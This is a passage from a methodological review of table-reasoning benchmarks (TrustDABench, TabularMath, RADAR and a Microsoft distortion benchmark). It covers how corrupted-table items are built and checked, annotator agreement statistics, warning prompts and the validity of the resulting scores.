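| Missing field | Removes a needed column, or makes the question depend on one that doesn't exist | 396 |
| Missing data | Blanks the values the question needs | 282 |
| Header conflict | Gives two different columns the same heading | 208 |
| Evidence conflict | Adds irreconcilable values for one fact | 148 |
| Missing later evidence | Removes what a later step of a longer analysis needs | 121 |
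| Missing file | Takes away one of several necessary files | 32 |
| Missing structure | Removes the sheet or heading structure that identifies the values | 18 |

The other twelve operators keep the original answer and account for 1,135 items. Five make modest edits by shuffling the rows, shuffling the columns, replacing a heading with a synonym, writing values in an equivalent form, or converting units. Four rearrange the data by switching a table between wide and long layouts, splitting it into linked tables, or reorganising an Excel file's headings or sheets. The last three add distractions: a column with a similar name, a group of irrelevant columns, and rows clearly marked as non-observations, such as totals or test records.

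Making sure that a question has no answer is harder than checking one that does, because the checker has to look for every way to work out the missing information. Suppose someone blanks the 24 in the Olympic table, but a note elsewhere in the file gives the total for the three Games as 50. A reader can subtract 14 and 12 from 50 to recover the 24, so a refusal would be wrong.

Language models did most of the work of making and checking the items in *TrustDABench*. One model chose suitable operators for each source question, and another edited the files. A program then compared the old and new files to confirm that the edit stayed within the operator's limits. Next, a third model checked that the original question had a unique answer, that the altered files no longer gave one, and that there was no reliable way to recover it. For items meant to keep the same answer, it instead recomputed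 the answer from both versions. Finally, experts from a panel of ten voted on whether each item was valid, and an item stayed only if at least 90% of the votes were in favor. About 86% of the candidates remained.

According to the paper's main text, the checking model does not see the plan for the change, but in the published prompts this is true only for the answer-preserving items. For the 1,205 unanswerable items, the prompt includes the plan, a summary of the edit and the expected refusal. The experts saw the construction record too, so the procedure has no blind check for these items. Someone who already knows why a question is supposed to be unanswerable may not search very hard for an answer, and a few of these questions may well have one.

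Errors in the items are unlikely to explain the results, though, because the refusal scores are so low. A language model judge gave 1 point for a refusal with the right reason, half a point for noticing the problem but answering anyway, and nothing for any other response. GPT-5.5 had the best average score of the eight models, 24.21%, and the others ranged from 6.04% to 14.92%. Even GPT-5.5 gave no valid refusal on about two-thirds of the unanswerable questions. In most of the failures the makers examined, the model answered without mentioning a problem. The same models did much better on the answer-preserving changes. Claude-Sonnet-5, the most consistent, failed only 9.10% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

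Across all eight models, the average refusal score was 16.49% when information was deleted and 0.46% when it conflicted. In Wolff and Hulsebos's tests, models also mentioned missing values far more often than duplicate rows, though the gap was smaller. A likely reason is that a program stops when a column is missing but can still compute a number from conflicting data. For example, when a file has two columns with the same heading, pandas adds ".1" to the second heading and the code runs without an error. *TrustDABench* describes the models' behavior as a tendency to use any approach that runs, without checking whether the data justify it. Warning the models about possible faults raised their scores considerably, especially for the stronger models, but the scores remained low.

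### Refusing everything

A refusal score alone can mislead, because a model that refuses every question gets full marks on the unanswerable ones. The test also needs solvable questions under the same instructions. *TabularMath* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of question. It turns word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics questions, into tables and damages some of them.

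In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. The table version puts these numbers in one row among 20 similar rows for other people. The version with missing information leaves the number of eggs she eats blank. Wolff and Hulsebos counted blanks as zero, which would make her earnings $24, but Tian and colleagues accept only a refusal to answer. In the contradictory version, an extra column says that Janet has 12 eggs for sale, although the other numbers leave her with nine.

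The models' prompt included a note that the table might have omissions. The results below are percentages for four of the 18 models, all of them now old.

| Model | Refused, missing | Refused, contradictory | Solved, solvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.8 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4 | 80.2 | 21.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.2 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.6 | 10.4 | 29.6 |

On the two refusal columns alone, the small Qwen model looks as good as DeepSeek-V3 and much better than GPT-4. But it solved hardly any of the solvable problems, and Tian and colleagues say some small models have high refusal scores because they reject most questions. Like the newer models in *TrustDABench*, GPT-4 is weak on contradictions. It refused four in five problems with missing information but only one in five with contradictions.

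The paper gives inconsistent counts of the problems behind these percentages. The main text gives 500 problems of each faulty type in the imperfect set, but the appendix gives 1,000 problems in total, with 500 solvable and 250 of each faulty type. The appendix is probably right, since most of the published refusal rates are multiples of 0.4%, which is one problem in 250.

Models also solved fewer problems with sound tables when the table might have been faulty. GPT-4 solved 78.4% of the ordinary problems of medium difficulty, compared with 64.3% of the solvable problems in the mixed set, which were equally difficult. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 87.6% to 68.6%. The two sets of problems weren't identical, so these differences are approximate.

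A model may also be right to answer some of the problems with contradictory tables. In the egg table that Tian and colleagues print, the number for sale disagrees with the other columns in all 21 rows, not just in Janet's. Someone who checked a few rows might reasonably decide the column records something else, perhaps the eggs customers had ordered. The question says that Janet sells the remainder, which is nine, so an answer of $18 is defensible, yet it would count as a failure to refuse. If many of the contradictory problems are like this one, GPT-4 did better on them than its 21.1% suggests.

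### Where experts would repair differently

Data analysts also disagree about how to handle faults that everyone can see. *RADAR* prints taxi data with its prompts that include one ride with 17 passengers and another with 32, and the task is to find the total number of passengers. One analyst would discard both rides because a taxi can't hold that many people. Another would object that leaving a ride out of the total treats it as having no passengers. She might enter 1 for each ride, the usual value in that column, which makes the total higher by two. A third would ask the data's owner what happened. Exact-match grading against a single answer key can mark at most one of them correct.

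Stating a repair rule in advance removes only some of this ambiguity. In the taxi table with the fare of −1, another ride has a drop-off time of 99:99. The prompt's rule is to discard a row if its data are irrecoverable. Applied literally, the rule removes both rides and leaves an average of $3.49 per mile. But the question doesn't involve times, so a sensible analyst would keep the ride with the bad time and answer $3.27.

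*RADAR* includes only faults with one objectively correct repair, and it acknowledges that this excludes cases with several plausible corrections. The restriction is reasonable because a program can score every answer against a single key, without a language model judge whose verdicts may vary. However, the scores then measure only whether a model can find a fault and apply the prescribed repair, not whether it can choose a repair that suits the purpose of the analysis. The restriction also favours tables with built-in checks, such as birth years next to an age gap, and ordinary spreadsheets often have no such checks.

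The restriction also leaves no room for an answer that explains its assumptions. Suppose the Olympic entry for 1900 is blank and a model replies that the average is 13, leaving out 1900 because its figure is missing. Many people would find this more useful than a bare refusal. *RADAR* would give it full credit. *TrustDABench* would give it half, because the model noticed the gap but still gave an answer. Tian and colleagues would give it none, because they count only refusals.

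A benchmark could keep disputed items by accepting several answers. *RADAR*'s code already allows more than one recovered table for each damaged one, though the benchmark uses only one. Each additional accepted answer makes it more likely that a careless answer will pass. If the key for the −1 entry accepted both 13, from dropping the row, and 8.7, from replacing the −1 with zero, an answer of 8.3 would still fail. But if the cell were blank instead, a program that automatically fills blanks with zeros would get 8.7 and pass. The benchmark's makers would have to compare the careless answer with every accepted answer, not just the preferred one.

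The question can also state the repair, for example by asking for the average over all Games with a valid figure. This settles the answer but hints that some figures are invalid, so the clean version needs the same wording. In a small set, experts could instead repair the disputed tables independently and record each choice and why they made it. A model would then get credit for any answer that follows from one of these repairs, provided it stated the matching assumption. Someone would have to read the responses, since exact match can't detect an assumption, but ten disputed items with three attempts each would produce only 30 responses per model.

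## Making the pairs and checking each one

The two versions of the Microsoft benchmark were made in nearly opposite ways. For the 50-item set, two experts wrote the questions and damaged the tables by hand, so they could build each fault around its question. For the 506-item set, Dutta and colleagues took existing questions, used a program to produce thousands of damaged tables, and threw most of them away. Experts working by hand spend most of their time making pairs, but once someone has written the program, making more pairs takes almost no extra work, and people spend their time deciding which ones to keep.

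The two sets may have taken similar total effort. For the 50-item set, two people working five eight-hour days comes to 80 hours. The annotators of the 506-item set made at least 740 judgements, because they looked at 640 candidates, 100 of them at least twice. At five minutes per judgement, which is only a guess, that is about 62 hours, plus the time to write the program.

### From 3,891 candidates to 506

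Dutta and colleagues sampled 500 questions from WikiTableQuestions with their tables and answers. Their program damaged the tables in fixed, repeatable ways and was designed to place each fault where it would affect the answer. It produced 3,891 candidates, or almost eight per question. Claude Opus 4.5 then filtered the candidates in two stages, and five annotators from an IT company checked those that passed.

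| Filter | What a pair had to satisfy | Before | After | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, first stage | The damage does not violate the table's meaning | 3,891 | 1,195 | 30.7% |
| Model, second stage | The answer still fits the question, but a reader has to work it out differently | 1,195 | 640 | 53.6% |
| Five annotators | The same guidelines as the model | 640 | 506 | 79.1% |

Overall, 13% of the candidates survived.

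The first stage should remove pairs in which the damage destroys information, such as by overwriting a figure in a table. But a judge that has the clean table can use it to identify the fault, and may overestimate how easily someone without that table could repair it. Human checkers who see both versions may make the same mistake.

The second stage should remove faults that make no difference to the question. However, a fault can change how a careful reader works out the answer without changing the answer a careless reader gets. The criterion doesn't exclude such a pair, even though a model can pass it without detecting the fault. This may be why some faults in the final set, as described earlier, aren't in the cells needed to answer the question.

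The annotators' verdicts give some idea of the model's accuracy as a filter. They rejected 134 of the 640 pairs it had passed, or about one in five. Nobody reports checking the 3,251 candidates that the model rejected. If 5% of them were good, the filter lost about 160 usable pairs. With so many candidates, that would hardly matter if the losses were random. But a model that overlooks a subtle shift may conclude that the calculation hasn't changed and discard the pair, and a robustness test needs subtle faults. (Filtering with a model can bias a set in other ways too.)

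A simple remedy is to have people judge a random sample of the rejected candidates, perhaps 100, without telling them what the model decided. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers who grade answers with a model to state whether they compared the model with human graders. A model that selects the questions also needs to be compared with human judges.

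The filters also affect the mix of distortions. Misread characters make up 20% of the final set and merged content 19%, while footnotes make up only 4%. Dutta and colleagues don't break down the 3,891 candidates by type in their account of the construction, so readers can't tell whether footnotes were rare from the start or the filters removed most of them.

### Recomputing the printed items

Readers can check the items that Dutta and colleagues print in full. The careless answers below are what a reader would get by recalculating the printed tables without noticing anything wrong. The first three items are from the 50-item set, and the other three illustrate types of distortion in the 506-item set.

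| Table | Question, in short | Right answer | Careless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments | Which three destinations received the most weight? | Singapore, Sydney, London | Singapore, Sydney, London |
| Timesheet | How many employees worked overtime? | 8 | 10 |
| City populations | Which three cities grew most? | Appleton, Baraboo, Beloit | Antigo, Beaver Dam, Bayfield |
| Airports | How many more passengers did the top airport have than Palma de Mallorca? | 77,631 | 43,958 or 77,631 |
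| Darts | Who was the last player to win? | Michael van Gerwen | Raymond van Barneveld |
| Golf | Is the United States or Scotland better? | United States | United States |

The shipment distortion isn't consequential, but the same table would be usable with a different question. Asked for the total weight sent to Singapore, a careful reader would answer 183.1 kilograms and a careless one 1.085.

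The timesheet item works only because neither of the two employees in the displaced rows had worked overtime. If both had, a careless reader would have counted them for the wrong reason and still got the right total.

The population item also has a consequential distortion, but its question is ambiguous. Appleton gained the most residents, growing by 2,536 from 70,087 to 72,623, but that is an increase of only 3.6%, and smaller cities in the table grew by a larger percentage. The answer key is right only if "growth" means the number of residents gained. A model that repairs the table correctly and then ranks the cities by percentage will be marked wrong. It will probably rank them the same way on the clean table, so the ambiguity lowers both scores and doesn't necessarily add to the accuracy drop. But if the model switches between the two readings from one run to the next, it can look fragile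 when it isn't. Asking which three cities gained the most residents would remove the ambiguity.

In the airport table, the distortion merges the first two rows, so the rank reads "12" and the passenger cell contains both 105,349 and 92,502. A reader who looks for the lowest rank number finds Faro, in third place, and gets 71,676 − 27,718 = 43,958. Another reader might take the first row as the top airport and the first number in its cell as the passenger count, and get the right answer, 77,631, without noticing that two airports share the row. The person checking a pair therefore needs to try several careless methods.

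In the darts table, the distortion splits two winning records across two rows each, with the player's name in one row and "Won" in the next. A program that drops incomplete rows loses both wins and returns van Barneveld, whose last win was in 2010, instead of van Gerwen, who won in 2013.

The golf table counts victories in major championships. Misread characters turn the American total from 258 into "Z58" and the Scottish total from 54 into "S4". Dutta and colleagues warn that a model shouldn't simply compare the strings, but doing so gives the right answer, because Z comes after S. A reader could also use the undamaged U.S. Open figures, 80 and 12, instead of the totals. The pair is therefore a poor test of whether a model can repair misread digits.

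Comparing the careless answer with the key, as in *RADAR* and the procedure for vertical shifts, would catch the golf and shipment items. But WikiTableQuestions gives only the answers, so someone would have to write the calculation for each question. One person can do this in a spreadsheet for 50 items.

### What 83% agreement means

Dutta and colleagues had at least two annotators label each of 100 candidates to see whether they applied the guidelines consistently. The annotators agreed 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.11. A newer measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.79, and Dutta and colleagues use it as their main evidence that the annotations are reliable.

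Both measures have the form

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

where $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ is a baseline for agreement by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. For accept-or-reject decisions, the baselines are

$$A_e^{\kappa} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

$$A_e^{AC1} = 2p(1 - p)$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of items that the two annotators accept, and *p* is their average. The baseline for kappa is how often the annotators would agree if each accepted items at random at their usual rate.

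Dutta and colleagues don't report how many items each annotator accepted, but 83% agreement and an AC1 of 0.79 together imply an average acceptance rate between about 88% and 91%. The following reconstruction, for two typical annotators and 100 items, has an average acceptance rate of 89.5% and reproduces all three published figures.

| | Second accepts | Second rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
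| First accepts | 81 | 12 | 93 |
| First rejects | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

For kappa, the baseline is 0.93 × 0.86 + 0.07 × 0.14 = 0.8096, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.83 - 0.8096}{1 - 0.8096} = 0.11$$

For AC1, the baseline is 2 × 0.895 × 0.105 = 0.188, so

$$AC1 = \frac{0.83 - 0.188}{1 - 0.188} = 0.79$$

Two people who accepted items at random at these rates would agree on about 81 items in 100. The annotators agreed on 83, which is why kappa is close to zero. Only two items were rejected by both annotators, and they disagreed on 17.

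Kappa is hard to trust here because nearly every item is acceptable, so even careful annotators have few chances to agree on a rejection, and the score depends on a handful of items. If both annotators had rejected two of the items they disagreed on, one that only the first had rejected and one that only the second had, kappa would have risen from 0.11 to 0.27, while AC1 would have risen only from 0.79 to 0.81. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several forms of kappa, and it recommends AC1 for small samples with skewed labels. Dutta and colleagues had such a sample because the language model had already removed most of the bad candidates. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of locating events in videos, also uses AC1 because its checkers accept most items. For its surgical videos, 83% agreement gives an AC1 of 0.782.

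However, a high AC1 doesn't prove that the annotators can recognise a bad pair. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that the AC1 baseline cannot exceed 0.5. With two categories, the baseline falls as the acceptance rate moves away from 50%. If the two annotators in the reconstruction had accepted items at random at the same rates, their expected AC1 would have been 0.77, barely below the published 0.79. *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites the objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what is measured and does not repair the original estimate.

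Dutta and colleagues describe 0.79 as "substantial" agreement. The label comes from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and 0.00 to 0.20 is slight. Landis and Koch acknowledged that their boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. A guide for radiologists, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, advises against using the scale for AC1 because AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable. Reporting both measures, as Dutta and colleagues did, is still better than reporting either alone. Language researchers with very unbalanced labels have also reported both, as *Counting on Consensus* (2026) notes.

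The reconstructed counts are more useful in practice than either coefficient. When one annotator accepted an item, the other rejected it 9.5% of the time. At that rate, a second annotator would reject about 48 of the 506 accepted pairs. When one annotator rejected an item, the other also rejected it only 19% of the time, so a second annotator would accept most of the 134 rejected pairs. Both estimates are rough, partly because the annotators accepted 79% of all 640 candidates but apparently about 89% of the 100 they labelled at least twice. The 100 may have been easier, or Dutta and colleagues may have dropped disputed items. They give no rule for settling disagreements in their description of the annotation.

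A better test would mix deliberately faulty pairs into the annotators' batch. Someone could take 20 good pairs, overwrite a needed figure in ten, and change the question in the other ten so that the careless answer is right. The share that annotators reject is direct evidence of how well they recognise bad pairs. If an annotator catches 15 of the 20, that person would miss a faulty pair about one time in four. Two such annotators would both miss it about one time in sixteen, provided they don't tend to miss the same faults. The same batch could test a language model before anyone uses it as a filter.

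### Whether people can repair the tables

Dutta and colleagues write that humans can often identify such errors and mentally correct them, and they call the tables "human-recoverable". The benchmark depends on this assumption, which they support with expert judgement. For the 50-item set, the evidence is the judgement of the two experts who made it. For the 506-item set, annotators judged whether each pair met the guidelines. Dutta and colleagues report how many pairs people accepted, but not how many distorted questions people answered correctly.

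This matters most for vertical shifts. Even with a warning and in its best setting, Opus 4.6 answered only 70% of the 61 vertical-shift items correctly, and no other model did better. People might easily solve the 18 items it missed, or some shifts may have left too few clues for anyone to solve the item, for instance in columns that already had blanks. Without results from people, readers can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

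Gardner and colleagues set a precedent by testing people on edited questions. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, go further and recommend testing people under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) also points to research on carefully matched conditions. If the model can run Python on a file containing a table, the human solvers should at least get the file and a spreadsheet program. Otherwise they may fail a question because adding up 25 shipments by hand is tedious.

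Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because they want to compare AI with people in general. The makers of a table benchmark could reasonably choose office workers or data analysts, who would otherwise repair the corrupted tables. But they need to say whom they tested, because someone who rarely opens a spreadsheet might miss a distortion that an accountant spots immediately.

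A blind test of the 50-item set could work as follows.

1. Recruit ten solvers who have not written or checked any of the items, and divide them into two groups of five.
2. Give the first group items 1 to 25 with clean tables and items 26 to 50 with distorted ones. Give the second group the reverse. Mix the order. Nobody sees both versions of a table, so nobody can remember the clean answer.
3. Give the solvers the same instructions as the models, without mentioning distortions. Record each answer and how long it took.
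4. When they have answered everything, tell them that some tables are faulty. Let them revise their answers and ask them to describe every repair.
5. Score all answers with the same key and the same rules as the models' answers.

The first answers show how often people notice the faults on their own, and the revised answers whether they can repair them after the warning. An item that people solve only after the warning is recoverable but easy to miss, and the comparison with an unwarned model should take this into account. The warning has to come at the end because it makes people suspicious of every later table.

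The clean versions are a control. If solvers fail both versions of an item, the question or the answer key is probably flawed. If they solve the clean version but fail the distorted one even after the warning, the distortion has probably destroyed something they needed. With the population item, some solvers would probably rank the cities by percentage on the clean table, which would expose the ambiguity.

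Five solvers per version are enough to screen items but not to measure the difficulty of each one precisely. Suppose an item stays in the set if at least four of the five solve its distorted version. If 90% of all potential solvers could solve it, the chance that it stays is

$$0.9^5 + 5 \times 0.9^4 \times 0.1 = 0.92$$

If only half could solve it, the chance would be 19%. With three solvers, at least two of whom must succeed, the chances would be 97% and 50%, so half of the doubtful items would pass.

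At three minutes per question, the 500 first answers would take 25 hours, far less than the two experts spent making the set. The same test on all 506 items would take about 250 hours. Testing a random 100 items would take 50 hours and give a fair estimate of how many pairs people can solve, but it wouldn't identify the bad pairs among the other 406.

Whatever the makers decide, they should publish the details. McCaslin and colleagues ask testers to report the human sample, how they recruited it, the human scores, how the conditions differed from the AI test, and how they elicited people's performance. If nobody tested people, they ask testers to explain why and give another point of comparison. They wrote these rules for chemical and biological tests but expect many of them to apply elsewhere. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues reviewed 284 papers by hand and more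 than 1,800 others with a language model's help, and found that many under-reported how people had evaluated long machine-written texts.

### A checklist for accepting a pair

The following checks would have caught the faults in the printed items. A program can do the third check, but people must do the others, though a model can help with the fourth.

1. **The clean question has one answer.** Two people who did not write the question answer it from the clean table, and both get the key.
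2. **The wording allows one reading.** Someone looks for other reasonable meanings of words such as "growth", "best" and "last". If another meaning gives a different answer, the author rewrites the question.
3. **Only the intended cells changed.** A program compares the two files with the specification, undoes the distortion and gets the clean table back.
4. **Careless answers are wrong.** The checker tries at least three careless methods, such as trusting every heading, skipping incomplete rows and taking the first number in a cell. None of them gives an accepted answer.
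5. **The distorted table contains a clue.** The author records what should alert a reader, such as a blank at the top of a column or a total smaller than one of its parts.
6. **People can repair it.** At least four of five solvers who have never seen the clean table get the right answer from the distorted one, if necessary after a warning.
7. **Two checkers accept it independently.** If they disagree, a third person decides, and all three record their reasons. The checkers have already shown on deliberately faulty pairs that they can recognise a bad one.

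## Running both versions under the same conditions

The accuracy drop measures the effect of the distortion only if nothing else changes between the run with clean tables and the run with corrupted ones. Suppose an evaluator pastes the clean tables into the prompt as text but uploads the corrupted ones as spreadsheet files. The accuracy drop then also includes any errors the model makes because it has trouble opening the files.

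Six conditions need to match. The table gives one way in which each can distort the result.

| Condition | How it can create a drop | How it can hide one |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Only the clean run asks for a bare answer | Only the corrupted run has a warning about faults |
| Table format | The corrupted tables are in a format the model reads less well | Converting the file removes the fault |
| Tools | Only the clean run can execute code | Neither run can, and the model fails both versions for lack of arithmetic |
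| Attempts | The clean run gets more of them | Both runs need only one success in several tries |
| Sampling settings | A length limit cuts off the extra reasoning that a repair needs | The corrupted run gets more reasoning effort |
| Scoring | The scorer rejects a right answer that comes with an account of the repair | The scorer accepts a refusal as right |

Some of these problems arise even when the settings are identical. For the 50-item set, Dutta and colleagues capped each response at 8,196 tokens. If a model could run code, they also told it to debug a failed script and retry up to five times. A script that works the first time on the clean table may need several tries on the damaged one, so both limits are more likely to affect the corrupted run. Evaluators can check this by counting how often each run reaches either limit.

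### Results by input and tools

Dutta and colleagues ran each frontier model on the 506-item set in five conditions. In the file-only condition, the model gets no preview of the table and has to open the file in a *code sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can run Python. In the other four, the prompt contains the table as text or as an image, with or without the sandbox. The text version uses Markdown, which marks columns with vertical bars, because Markdown keeps the layout of a shifted table better than comma-separated values do.

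These are the results with text and a sandbox, in percent. The last column is for runs with a *warning prompt*, an instruction telling the model that the table may be distorted.

| Model | Clean | Distorted | Drop | Distorted, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.99 | 65.02 | 18.97 | 74.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.55 | 78.85 | 8.70 | 84.46 |

The abstract's 68% is roughly the average unwarned score on distorted tables across all ten combinations of model and condition. Opus 4.6 had the highest of the ten scores, 78.85%.

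Adding up the results that Dutta and colleagues report for each distortion type gives the warned scores in every condition:

| Input | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| File only, with sandbox | 74.5 | 83.2 |
| Text | 64.2 | 76.4 |
| Text, with sandbox | 74.1 | 84.5 |
| Image | 60.2 | 68.1 |
| Image, with sandbox | 71.7 | 84.0 |

The sandbox raised these scores by 8 to 16 points. With it, neither model's score varied by more than three points between file, text and image.

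A higher score on distorted tables doesn't necessarily mean a smaller drop, though, because code also makes arithmetic on clean tables more reliable. GPT-5.1's results on the 50-item set are an extreme case. Given text and no sandbox, it answered 48% of the questions correctly with clean tables and 40% with distorted ones. With a sandbox, it answered 96% and 48% correctly. The drop grew from 8 points to 48 even though the model solved more of the distorted items. Without code, it had already failed 52% of the clean questions, so there were fewer correct answers for the distortions to change.

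Code can also make a model worse at handling a distortion. When GPT-5 was given images of the 50-item tables without a warning, it solved 11 of the 12 horizontal shifts without a sandbox and only four with one. It may have stopped reading the image and relied on the column headings in the file. With a warning, it solved 11 again. *RADAR* reports a similar problem with code.

Both runs also need to include the same items. Opus 4.6's warned score of 84.46% can't be out of 506 answers, since 427 correct would give 84.39% and 428 would give 84.58%. It fits 424 correct out of 502, and judging by the breakdown by type, the four missing items probably all have merged content. Counting them as errors would lower the score only to 83.79%. But if damaged files crash more runs than clean ones, leaving out the crashed runs will understate the drop.

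### Vertical shifts

Scores vary far more between types of distortion than between inputs. The scores below are for text input with a sandbox and a warning. The item counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Distortion | Items | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical shift | 61 | 36.1 | 57.4 |
| Injected footnotes | 22 | 63.6 | 81.8 |
| Merged content | 95 | 65.3 | 74.7 |
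| Label mismatch | 32 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Misread characters | 101 | 79.2 | 91.1 |
| Swapped decimal separators | 70 | 85.7 | 91.4 |
| Split content | 31 | 90.3 | 93.5 |
| Horizontal shift | 56 | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| Stray characters | 38 | 94.7 | 94.7 |

Vertical shifts make up 12% of the items but about 30% of GPT-5.4's errors and a third of Opus 4.6's. They have the lowest score of the nine types in all ten combinations of model and condition that included a warning. Dutta and colleagues write that the best result on vertical shifts is 57.38%, but their table shows 70.49% for Opus 4.6 in the file-only condition. GPT-5.4 also did best on them in that condition, at 42.6%. Opening the file may have led both models to inspect the layout more closely, though GPT-5.4 got only four more items right than it did with text and a sandbox, and Opus 4.6 only eight more.

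Dutta and colleagues suggest that models learn what a table means from its headings and first few rows and overlook the overall layout. They also observed models treating the shift as a routine cleaning problem and deleting blank cells or misaligned columns. In the Olympic example, such a clean-up removes the row for 1896, which has a blank under Nations, and the bottom row, which has a 12 but no city. The resulting table still wrongly lists 14 nations for Paris and 24 for St. Louis, and it no longer contains the two rows that hinted at the shift.

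### What a warning changes

The warning is a single instruction added to the prompt, telling the model to correct any structural or semantic inconsistencies, such as shifted rows or columns, before the analysis. Vertical shifts are still the hardest type even when the prompt mentions shifted columns. In the 50-item set, when GPT-5.2 had the table as text, it solved all 12 horizontal shifts and three of the 11 vertical ones, both with and without the warning.

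Across the 506-item set, the warning helped both models. With text and a sandbox, GPT-5.4 regained 9.1 of the 19.0 points it had lost and Opus 4.6 regained 5.6 of 8.7. But these figures compare distorted tables with a warning to clean tables without one. The published tables give no accuracy for clean tables with a warning. For Opus 4.6, the full comparison would look like this:

| Tables | No warning | Warning |
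|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.55 | Not reported |
| Distorted | 78.85 | 84.46 |

The missing run, on clean tables with the warning, would measure how much accuracy a model loses by making needless repairs. Some columns legitimately begin with a blank, perhaps because nobody counted the nations at the first Games. A model that expects shifted columns might move the whole column up and get a wrong answer from a correct table. If the warning lowered Opus 4.6's clean accuracy to 84.46%, its accuracy drop under the warning would be zero, but only because it had got worse at reading clean tables.

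Whether a warning is worth using depends on how common damaged tables are. Let *C* and *D* be the accuracies on clean and distorted tables without the warning, and $C_w$ and $D_w$ the accuracies with it. If a share *q* of tables is distorted, the warning changes overall accuracy by

$$q(D_w - D) - (1 - q)(C - C_w)$$

If one table in ten is distorted, a loss of 1.0 point on clean tables would cancel GPT-5.4's gain of 9.1 points on distorted ones. For Opus 4.6, a loss of 0.6 points would cancel the gain. On 506 clean tables, these losses amount to about five extra errors for GPT-5.4 and three for Opus 4.6.

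Such a loss is plausible, since warnings sometimes reduced accuracy even on distorted tables. In the 50-item set, Mistral 7B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-5.1 with text and no sandbox each solved three fewer distorted items after the warning. Dutta and colleagues suggest that the warning conflicted with the first two models' trained habit of calculating directly from the table, which led to hesitation or useless checks. The models that Tian and colleagues tested also seemed to solve fewer sound problems when the prompt mentioned possible omissions.

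Running the clean tables again with the warning prompt would fill the gap, and it requires no new questions or answer keys. The evaluator should save the model's code and count how often the code changes a clean table, because some needless repairs won't affect the answer. In another run, the evaluator could ask the model to check the table carefully without telling it which faults to look for. This would separate the benefit of extra care from the benefit of a hint about the faults.

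### When models notice

A model can notice a fault while inspecting the table, or only after its code crashes or returns an odd result. To find out which was more common, Dutta and colleagues read the reasoning or code behind correct answers on distorted tables in the 50-item set. They labelled each answer by whether the model dealt with the distortion before running its analysis or discovered it afterwards.

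With file or text input, GPT-5.2 dealt with the distortion before solving the problem in at least 80% of its correct answers. With images, it started from a wrong reading in about 70% of its correct answers and corrected the reading later.

A model that misses the corruption at first can detect it later only if something visibly goes wrong. If a date appears in a column of numbers, a calculation may fail and prompt the model to recheck the table. A vertical shift usually leaves only numbers in the column, so the code still runs, as GPT-5's script did on the timesheet when the model had no warning. With the warning, GPT-5 wrote a script that looked for rows with no entry number and a timesheet code under "Date", moved them back one cell, and counted correctly.

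A warning seemed to help two weaker models detect distortions earlier, but the numbers are tiny. Among the semantically distorted items it solved, TableLLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for tables, detected the distortion early in one of three without the warning and three of four with it. The distilled DeepSeek model's early detection rate rose from 47% to 86%, mainly on structural distortions, but its overall accuracy on distorted tables fell from 60% to 54%.

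Dutta and colleagues examined only correct answers, so their results can't show how often models noticed a fault but repaired it badly. The two labels also don't cover a model that answers correctly without noticing any fault, which is possible with the shipment table. Labelling all 50 responses, with "never noticed" as a third option, would separate failures to detect a fault from failures to repair it.

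### How much scores vary without any damage

Even harmless changes to a prompt or table can alter a model's score. An evaluator needs to know how much the score varies from such changes to judge whether a drop of, say, five points is meaningful.

In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested language models on different versions of the same tables. They sampled about 100 examples from each of ten existing datasets and wrote every table in seven formats, including Markdown, HTML, JSON and comma-separated values. In each format, they used the original table and four altered versions, with rows shuffled, columns shuffled, rows and columns transposed, or empty rows added. Each example therefore had 35 versions with the same right answer, and they ran these on 14 models from 2024.

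No format was best overall. On WikiTableQuestions, the source of the 506-item set, the gap between a model's best and worst format ranged from 2 to 9 points and averaged about 4. GPT-5.4's 19-point drop is well above this range, and Opus 4.6's 8.7-point drop is near the top of it. The comparison is loose because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested older models and scored these answers by word overlap instead of exact match. The Microsoft benchmark also uses the same format for both versions, so a difference between formats can't have caused its drops. The range indicates how much a model's score may change when only a table's format changes.

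Average scores hide much of the instability because many answers changed and most of the changes cancelled out. The four alterations changed overall scores by about three points on average, in no consistent direction. But the gap between an example's best and worst scores across the 35 versions averaged 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, even for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest model.

Model rankings were also unreliable when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used only one version of each prompt. Using 50 examples in two versions gave rankings about as consistent as 100 examples in one. This is useful for small expert-made sets, because adding a second format takes only computing time. But it adds no new questions, so it can't make up for a narrow choice of tables.

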